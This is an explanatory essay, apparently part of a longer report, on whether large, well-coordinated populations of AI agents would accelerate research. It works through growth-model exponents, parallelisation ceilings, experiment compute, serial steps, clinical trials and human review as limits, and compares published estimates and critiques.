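The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem used each other's results constantly, while agents looking for one clever idea can mostly work apart. An experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler suggests that this difference matters in general. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, describes how the three researchers compared isolated agents with agents that could communicate and build on each other's technology in a shared simulated world. The world served as a shared memory. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Ants do it when they follow scent trails left by other ants, without signalling each other directly.

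Interaction helped most when success depended on "building and maintaining a technological ecology," meaning many technologies that depend on one another. It helped less when the aim was only to find a single record-setting object. This makes sense, because a lucky agent can find the best object alone, but a group can build and maintain a whole system of tools faster than any single agent.

By this reasoning, communication should matter a lot when agents build a large library of theorems, and less when they search for a counterexample. The Navier–Stokes proof probably involved both. The groups first searched for an approach, which they could do separately, and then had to turn the best one into a complete proof, which would have benefited more from communication. If so, OpenAI was right to combine the groups' insights only after they had worked apart for a while.

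The agents in SwarmWorld also organised themselves. Without being assigned roles, some became explorers, builders or maintainers, and others spread ideas between groups. In the mature society, agents formed lasting neighbourhoods that worked on related technologies, with a few local hubs and some agents linking the neighbourhoods. Most agents therefore didn't need to deal with most of the others. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff set up the groups and used Codex to connect them. SwarmWorld suggests that agents could eventually do some of this themselves, though mistakes matter much less in a simulated world than in a laboratory with a limited budget.

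## How cheaper coordination changes the speed of research in growth models

OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on a single problem. A whole field could use that many agents, or a million, only if it had enough useful work for them all to do at once, which is the fifth premise of the coordination argument. Forecasters of AI progress have borrowed an equation from growth economics that relates the speed of research to the number of researchers.

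### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied inventors' ages) introduced the equation in 1995. In the form that AI forecasters use, it reads:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work developers can get from a given amount of computing power. The exponent λ is the one from the earlier example of crowded laboratories. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls it the stepping-on-toes effect, because people who do research at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. He calls β the fishing-out effect, because later ideas are harder to find. For example, if β is 0.5 and a field's technology has become four times as good, the technology improves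 at half the percentage rate unless the field adds researchers.

The table shows how much faster progress becomes, at first, when a field gets 1,000 times as many researchers.

| λ | Speed with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore makes research four times as fast at this size, and the advantage grows with the population. With a million times as many researchers, research is 1,000 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 16,000 times as fast if λ is 0.7.

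The extra speed doesn't last if the number of researchers then stays the same. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.417, progress starts out 32 times as fast but returns to its original pace once the technology is about 4,000 times better.

### When better software means more researchers

A better drug doesn't create more chemists, but better AI software could create more AI researchers once agents do all the research. If a new version of the software needs half as much computing power to run an agent, a company can run twice as many agents on the computers it already has. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

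growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next one. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than the additional agents can make up for. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β.

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.)

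Researchers can estimate the ratio r from history without knowing either exponent. For technology to improve at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a field's software doubled in efficiency six times while its research effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

Better software can also make each agent more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains increase the effective number of researchers in the same proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, smarter agents would speed up research by more than the equation implies.

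### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill argue in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

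Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly fully automated AI research could accelerate:

1. The average of the central estimates is 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often better software now halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.
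4. The pace becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months.

By then, AI companies would make as much progress in five weeks as they now make in a year. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from replacing people with agents, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level agents need about as much computing power as current ones. Leading AI companies now employ thousands.

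If the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down at this extreme. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and it may not apply to much faster growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. The paper finds that these two feedback loops can together overcome diminishing returns. Its simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, assumed that software research was fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change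 this as long as automation spread fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback within AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

All of this depends on r, and there are several reasons to distrust the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. That leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, which could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Most estimates also ignore progress made after a model's main training run, and including it would raise them.

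A more specific worry is that the estimates come from years when developers' computing power was growing rapidly. Some algorithms help a lot only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from bigger computers, and r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He wants the companies to publish data that would test this. It is also unclear whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks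 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting answers from two versions of its model.

### Human coordination is already in the estimates

The historical data come from human researchers, so any estimate of r includes the losses from people working in parallel. Agents that coordinated better would have a higher r than the people they replaced.

Suppose r is 1.2 and human researchers have a λ of 0.5, so β is about 0.417. If agents have a λ of 0.7 and ideas are just as hard for them to find, r rises to 0.7/0.417, or 1.68. By Chan and colleagues' method, again starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about six years with the human λ and in a little under two years with the agents' λ.

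The size of this effect depends on how badly humans coordinate, because r is multiplied by the ratio of the agents' λ to the human λ. If the human λ were only 0.3, agents with a λ of 0.7 would raise r from 1.2 to 2.8. If the human λ were already 0.7, the same agents would not raise r.

The human λ is hard to estimate. When research effort and technology both grow at fairly steady rates, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data but learn very little about either one separately. The average λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation is a sign of this problem. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas λ in this equation is normally assumed to be at most 1. A value above 1 would mean that adding researchers makes each one more productive. That isn't impossible, since researchers do help each other, but it is hard to reconcile with Brooks's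 law or with what economists believe about duplicated research.

The choice of λ affects how quickly research speeds up, even if the estimate of r is right. A λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 give an r of about 1.39. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36 give the same r, but λ then exceeds β by only 0.14 instead of 0.39, and the pace of research takes about 44 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

It would also be a mistake to combine exponents from different sources, because the β implied by a given history depends on λ. The average β of 1.01 goes with a λ of 1.40. If the true human λ is lower, the same history implies a lower β. Dividing a λ of 0.6 measured on agents by 1.01 would therefore give a misleading r of about 0.6, which suggests that progress would fade.

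### Three things better coordination could mean

The example above assumed that better coordination raises λ. People who say that agents coordinate better may mean something else, and growth models give very different results depending on the meaning.

Better coordination could multiply output by a fixed amount, whatever the size of the population. Removing the need to train agents when they join a project would have this effect, because the training effort Brooks describes rises only in proportion to headcount. Better coordination could also raise λ, which would make the advantage grow with the population. This would happen if agents avoided duplicating each other's work, or if, unlike people, they didn't shirk more in larger groups. Finally, better coordination could raise any limit on how many agents a field can use.

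The table compares these effects, starting from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.417. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better, and twenty make it about a million times better. The starting pace is 1, and where there is a ceiling, it stays fixed. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Coordination | Pace at the start | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, no ceiling | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
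| Output tripled once | 3 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| λ raised to 0.7 | 1 | 7.1 | 51 |
| Ceiling at 32 times the starting population | 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Ceiling at about 1,000 times the starting population | 1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Tripling output makes research three times as fast at every stage but leaves r unchanged, so if r were below 1, progress would still slow down. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, after about 16 doublings the pace would fall back to its level before the tripling. Raising λ to 0.6 in that example would make progress accelerate instead. The row for λ understates the benefit, because a company that already had a large population of agents would also get an immediate jump in speed.

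A fixed ceiling on how many agents a field can use eventually slows research, regardless of the other factors. Once the field reaches that ceiling, additional agents add nothing, while ideas continue to get harder to find. Raising the ceiling from 32 times the starting population to 1,000 times delays the slowdown by about five population doublings but doesn't prevent it.

The Universal Scalability Law described earlier also has such a ceiling, because output peaks at some team size. A single value of λ can therefore describe agents only over a limited range of population sizes.

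### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell argues that forecasters have left this ceiling out of their models. A factory owner who doubles everything, including land and machines, can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But repeating the same research adds little, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks for people or agents to do at the same time, and then combine the results.

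The standard equation allows for diminishing returns. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. But because every doubling multiplies the speed by the same factor, enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project. They have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of these tests at once, so the maximum speed of progress depends on their tools.

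Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. The term covers anything that helps people or agents divide research, carry it out at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results, including Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount that parallelisation technology can absorb. He thinks raw effort has usually been the smaller of the two, so economists could safely ignore the limit on how much could be absorbed. Automation could make raw effort grow so quickly that parallelisation technology becomes the limit instead.

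What happens next depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with research effort, the standard model's conclusions still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

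A simplified version of the model shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 0.417, as before, and the ceiling is already limiting research. If the ceiling rises at least tenfold each time software becomes ten times better, it doesn't slow the acceleration. If it rises between 6.8-fold and tenfold, research still accelerates, but less. At 6.8-fold, progress continues at a constant rate, and below that it slows down. With λ = 0.7, the ceiling has to rise only about 3.9-fold for the rate of progress to stay constant. Agents that lose less effort to duplication could therefore accelerate research even if the tools for coordinating them improved fairly slowly.

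Trammell accepts much of the argument that AI agents could coordinate easily, and thinks automation could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a project can use. But he doesn't conclude that the limit on that number would disappear, and a population that grows fast enough will eventually reach it.

If research is already accelerating quickly, even an enormous jump in a population's ceiling only slightly delays the date on which coordination becomes the problem. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a population that started a thousand times below its ceiling would reach it after ten doublings, or about 18 months. If it started a million times below, it would take about 19 months. The software would still become far better, because the higher ceiling allows another ten doublings.

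Ord's paper identifies a separate limit on acceleration, the generation time, which is how long it takes to build an improved AI system and use it to build the next one. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so the benefits of each advance feed back immediately. In practice they arrive in steps, and Ord proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless those steps shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each loop takes at least a month, for example, there can be no more than 12 in a year. Better coordination could make each loop more productive, and growth could still be much faster than exponential. But better coordination could shorten a loop only to the extent that coordination takes up part of that time.

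### How quickly the ceiling might rise

There is little evidence on how quickly parallelisation technology improves, but *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) gives some reason to expect rapid improvement. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need time to design organisations for agents carefully, much as they do when building a company. He now thinks he was wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do."

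If he is right, the agents would improve their own parallelisation technology, so each new generation of models might divide up work better than the last without human managers having to invent new methods. The ceiling would then rise as the software improved, which could be enough to sustain acceleration.

The number of agents that companies run together grew fast in 2026, but it measures only raw effort, and OpenAI's staff still did much of the organising in the Navier–Stokes run. Trammell also points out that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, so it may have its own diminishing returns.

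### Naam's objection that measured gains are small

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the standard models are far too optimistic about large populations, even before they reach a ceiling. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) distinguishes speed from intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. Naam agrees that many agents can solve many problems faster, but he argues that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

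Naam plots the gains from adding agents measured in experiments against the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one. The gap is large at 100 agents, and when he extends the curves to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude bigger.

The comparison depends heavily on the shape of the curves. If output rises with λ = 0.5, a hundred agents gain 4.2 of Naam's units and a billion gain about 14,600. If output rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents, a hundred agents gain 2 units and a billion gain only 9. The curves differ by a factor of about two at 100 agents, so small errors in the data could lead to very different conclusions about a billion. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like and that he will have to update as more comes in.

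He also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens are a poor measure of research effort because agents also use them to write and check code. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how many chips are available to run them, and because careful thought could lead to better experiments instead of more of them. If we used these measures anyway, λ would be about 0.1, and a thousand times as much effort would only double the speed of research. The figures are still a reason not to treat token use as research.

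### Ord's estimate of λ for agents

The best reply to Naam is Ord's direct estimate of λ, from an essay on AI swarms. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked in parallel, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents was worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

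If this holds for larger populations, a thousand agents would work 27 to 125 times as fast as one. Ord thinks λ is about the same for agents as for human teams. He had hoped it would be lower, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

His estimate contradicts the idea that large groups of agents are nearly useless, but it doesn't support the claim that agents coordinate much better than people. If agents and people have the same λ, replacing people with agents leaves r at its historical value. Automation would still supply far more researchers, but a large population of agents would be no more efficient than a human one of the same size. Clark expects the returns to improve as developers learn how to get agents to coordinate productively.

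Ord and Naam may both be right, because they measure different things. Ord compares a swarm with one agent that thinks for longer, which also has diminishing returns. If an agent's score on a hard test rises by 10 points every time it uses ten times as many tokens, then on Ord's figures ten agents would score about 5 to 7 points more than one, and a hundred would score 10 to 14 points more. From these same results, Naam would find that gains shrink rapidly with each added agent, while Ord would find a λ of 0.5 to 0.7. Ord's measure is closer to the one used in the research equation, which is about speed.

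The result also depends on whether research needs many separate advances or one outstanding one. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) describes simulations in which a task consists of many steps and each step can start only when earlier ones are finished. Chai scores the swarms both by the share of steps they complete and by the value of the single best step. These scores can grow at very different rates as agents are added. If a thousand agents work on separate tasks, they can complete up to a thousand times as many as one agent. But if they all attempt the same task and their results follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand only 3.2. A field that progresses through thousands of small improvements would therefore benefit much more from a large population than one that depends on a rare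 insight.

Naam's argument is strongest if some advances are beyond today's agents. In the equation, more effort always brings the next idea sooner, so a large enough group of mediocre researchers could eventually do anything. If that assumption is false, no value of λ would help. But Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the objection matters while the underlying models are still improving so quickly. A few next-generation agents might easily solve a problem that a million of today's can't.

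### Experiments that could measure λ

Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Trammell proposes an experiment that gives larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making it cheaper to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and measures how much progress each population makes in a fixed time.

If populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents made progress in the ratio 1 to 3.2 to 10 to 32, λ would be 0.5. If 1,000 agents did no better than 100, then 100 would already be close to the ceiling. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with better coordination software to find out whether it multiplies everyone's output, raises λ or moves the ceiling. Trammell stresses that they would have to distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the slowdown that occurs because the problem gets harder as the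 agents improve the model. They could do this by comparing how long each population takes to reach the same improvement, since every population would then have faced the same increase in difficulty.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues used a similar problem but didn't vary team size enough to measure λ. A large AI company could afford to run a thousand agents. The answer might not apply to other kinds of research, though, because NanoGPT is small enough for quick trials and anyone can measure whether a change helped.

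Trammell also suggests studying the order in which people found past improvements to NanoGPT. If two changes are each useful without the other, separate teams could have discovered them at the same time. If one helps only with the other in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and a larger population would have saved much less time.

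## What better coordination cannot speed up

Even perfectly coordinated agents would have to wait for things outside their control, such as for chips to become available or for a long training run or clinical trial to finish. The more of a project's time is spent waiting like this, the less the agents can speed it up.

Amdahl's law also applies to drug development, with trials as the serial share. A ten-year drug programme that includes six years of trials would still take six years if agents did all the other work instantly, making it only 1.7 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials and changing nothing else would make it 1.4 times as fast, and doing both would make it 3.3 times as fast.

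A company could also run ten programmes at once, if it could find enough money and patients. It might then produce ten times as many drugs, but the first would still take six years. Patients would be much better off with ten drugs than with one, but research that depends on a trial's result would have to wait just as long as before.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, worked out how limits like this apply to research in general. (This is Benjamin Jones, who also studied inventors' ages.) He divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. The answer depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly weak performance on one task holds back the rest. If r is the output of each task, then

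rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ).

The exponent θ (theta) measures the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and speed at one task would make up for slowness at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which behaves like Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

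An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. The estimates come from differences between people, so θ may be different for machines. But Jones points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

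The table shows how much faster research could get with θ = −1 if machines start out with a third of research spending.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That, plus 25% of what people do now | 4 times |
| That, plus 50% of what people do now | 9 times |
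| That, plus 90% of what people do now | 225 times |

These numbers are squares because the laboratory saves both time and money. If the machines' tasks go from taking a third of the time to taking none, research becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also saves a third of its budget, and if it spends that money on the remaining tasks, they go 1.5 times as fast too. Together, the two gains make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

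The second gain depends on being able to speed up the work by spending more money. A drug company can pay more clinics to recruit patients, but it can't find out within one year whether patients survive for five, however much it spends. The unsquared numbers are more realistic for such work, and using them would reduce the 225 in the last row to 15.

In Jones's model, better coordination among agents mainly makes AI more productive at the tasks it already does, which soon stops helping. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over roughly half of the tasks that people do now, however productive it is. With 60% of those tasks automated, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are today, and with 80%, only about ten times. A laboratory with a million well-coordinated agents might therefore gain more from automating one more step than from adding another million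 agents.

Jones expects the speedup to vary a lot between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so they might speed up only modestly.

### Computing power for experiments

Research done on computers still requires experiments, and adding agents doesn't add chips to run them on. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and a typical experiment needs 100 of them for a day. It can run 100 experiments a day whether it has a hundred agents or a million. The agents need chips too, so a larger population may leave fewer for experiments.

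In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed about a hypothetical scenario named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an episode that suggests chips are also scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power they used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers apparently had plenty of experiments waiting, although these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

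Researchers already train a series of small models and extrapolate to a bigger one, so the usual reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power were reliable, a company could test a thousand ideas with the computing power now needed for one. But small tests would miss an algorithm like the one in Davidson's hypothetical example, which helps much more in very large runs.

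Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

Coordination helps a little here, because agents that share their results don't need to repeat each other's experiments. If a fifth of a laboratory's experiments are accidental duplicates, removing them frees enough chips to run 25% more new ones, but the gain stops there because no duplicates remain.

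### Training runs and other chains of steps

Training a leading model can take three months or more. It consists of many small adjustments to the model's weights, each starting from the result of the previous one. More chips can make each adjustment faster or let it use more data, but they can't do all the adjustments at once. If each new model could start training only after the previous one had finished a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year.

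Developers have two ways around this. They can improve one model repeatedly through post-training, the shorter training that follows the main run, or they can make training more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every 4.5 months, a run that takes three months today would take about two weeks a year from now. Companies have usually used such savings to train a better model, but a company could instead use them to train each new model faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

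A training run illustrates serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that some problems can't be divided up. They use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to define these "inherently serial" problems, in which each step depends on earlier ones and extra processors can't replace the sequence. Their examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and making a series of decisions. To find where a billiard ball goes after its hundredth collision, for instance, a simulator normally has to calculate the first 99.

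*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the same idea to improving code and fixing bugs. This is plausible because each fix changes the program that the next one works on.

The hypothesis is about computation, so we can't use it to work out how long the chains in a research field are. But a simple example shows how many extra experiments it can take to replace a chain with parallel work. Suppose every experiment has two possible results, and the result determines which experiment comes next. Agents could avoid waiting by running the follow-up experiments for both results at the same time as the first one. Doing two steps at once takes three experiments, doing ten takes 1,023, and doing twenty takes more than a million. Running a thousand times as many experiments at once would therefore make research only about ten times as fast, and running a million times as many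 would make it about twenty times as fast.

Good guesses are much cheaper. If agents can predict each result with 90% accuracy, they can prepare only for the likely one. Ten experiments run at once would then get them through 6.5 steps on average, since any experiments after the first wrong guess are wasted. (Experiments with such predictable results also teach less, so this works best for routine steps.)

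Faster agents can finish a chain of sequential steps sooner without dividing it among themselves. The Navier–Stokes run took 88 hours, so the steps its proof required in sequence must have fit into that time. Some problems that occupied mathematicians for decades may have fairly short chains, at least for anyone who can think that quickly and knows where to start.

### Tests in the physical world

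Thinking faster doesn't help much when the slow step happens in a laboratory. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's system of research agents, before the team had published its answer. Within two days it suggested five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the team's.

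Starting with that idea would have saved the team years. But the team could tell which of Co-Scientist's five explanations was true only because it had already done the experiments.

In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicted about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of. In Jones's comparison, these predictions label many of the doors. But finding a promising material is often the beginning of a research project, because somebody still has to make the material, measure its properties and find a use for it.

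Automated laboratories can work all night and run many tests at once, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. They also can't make cells grow faster, and chemical reactions still take time.

Simulation could remove some of this waiting, since a good enough simulator replaces a physical test with a computation. AI has already done this for many questions about protein shapes. But researchers have to check a simulator against reality before they can trust it, and a whole patient is much harder to simulate than a protein.

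Agents can also help by choosing better candidates to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and neither had any benefit in tests on live human liver cells. Co-Scientist picked three, and two of them blocked the scarring. The test covered only five drugs, and it comes from the company that built the system. Still, the gain could be large. If, for example, better choices raised the success rate of drugs entering trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, though each trial would take just as long.

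### More activity than output

If AI speeds up only some stages of research, activity in those stages should rise much faster than finished results.

Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast and leaves the rest of software development unchanged. If coding is half of the work behind a release, a team can release software 1.5 times as often. Under Brooks's rule of thumb, in which coding takes only a sixth of the schedule, the team can release only about 1.1 times as often.

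According to Google DeepMind, the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most sciences. Agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, but many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments. Backlogs of untested ideas could therefore grow, though this isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has 20 and tests nine. Its backlog grows by 11 ideas a month instead of two, but it can test only the best nine of 20, where before it tested most of its ideas.

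For AI research, the evidence comes from OpenAI. The 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher that Naam cites and the 1.6-fold rise in experiments appear to come from the company's September report on research acceleration, although its text gives neither number. According to the report, experiments per active experimenter did reach a record in August 2026. The rise in tokens is also believable. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the value of the tokens OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about once a month, and seven doublings make a 128-fold increase.

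But the report cautions that OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, so agents can't account for all the extra experiments. On the other hand, it notes that a count per active experimenter misses any growth in the number of people who run experiments.

Token counts also exaggerate how much effort went into research. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If we count an agent's hour the same as a person's, total effort had grown at most about fourfold. Getting 1.6 times as many experiments from four times the effort corresponds to a λ of about 0.33, which is poor but much better than the 0.1 that token counts imply.

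Naam (2026) estimated in an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He admits he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. OpenAI thinks the pace of research probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, but it believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research.

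### Judging which results matter

A laboratory with thousands of agents also needs someone to decide which results are right and which are worth building on. At OpenAI, people still did most of this judging in 2026. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

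*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At that rate, if 10,000 agents each did a three-hour task, 5,400 of them would need help. If helping each one took ten minutes, that would require 900 hours of human attention every three hours, or 300 people doing nothing else. Better communication between agents would reduce this only if they could solve each other's problems.

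Research taste is the ability to choose good questions and experiments, and AI already has some of it. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

If chips limit AI research, better taste in choosing experiments has the same effect as more chips. An agent that needed only half as many experiments to get the same result would gain as much as it would from having twice as many chips for experiments. That is much more than the 25% gain from eliminating duplicates in the earlier example, and it doesn't require a large population. Copying still makes good taste more valuable, because a company can give every project an agent with the same taste, while a human laboratory has only a few people whose judgement everyone trusts. But the copies may all overlook the same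 idea.

Tests may make agents look better at research than they are. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that agents may do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. METR also complains that most tests of AI research ability report no human baseline, or only one based on 8 or 40 hours of work. Choosing an experiment for a given task is easier than choosing a research programme, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

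### Which limit comes first in each field

The ranking in this table is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured all these limits the same way across fields.

| Field | What would hold back well-coordinated agents first | Best way to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Choosing and understanding results | Better taste and shorter proofs |
| Software | Testing, and deciding what users need | Automatic tests and quick trials with users |
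| AI research | Computing power for experiments | Small experiments and better taste |
| Drug development | Trials in people | Better choice of candidates |
| Hardware | Manufacturing and construction | Simulating designs before building them |

Mathematics has the fewest outside limits on its speed. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and nobody has to wait for cells to grow or a factory to open. Coordination among agents therefore matters more in mathematics than in the other fields. But Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects serious "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. This would slow human mathematicians more than agents, which can build on a checked proof that no person has read. People would still want to understand the results and help decide which questions are worth answering.

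In software, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but the tests may not cover what users care about. Large teams of agents should do best when the aim is easy to specify, such as making an existing program faster without changing what it does. They would gain less on a new product, because developers have to see how people use one version before they know what to change in the next.

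AI research is software work too, but testing an idea can take thousands of chips. Choosing experiments well and running them at small scale both save computing power, so it may not remain the limit. If experiments used little enough of it, the three-month training run would be the next limit on progress.

Agents could soon have far more good drug candidates than clinics can test. Better coordination would help to prepare trials and share data from failed ones. But it would do little to shorten the six years of trials in the earlier example, and regulators would have to agree before a company could replace any of those trials with a simulation.

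Hardware is similar, since AI can speed up chip design much more easily than chip production. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, has already helped design the company's next generation of AI chips. But Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. These cycles also affect AI research, because its experiments run on chips.
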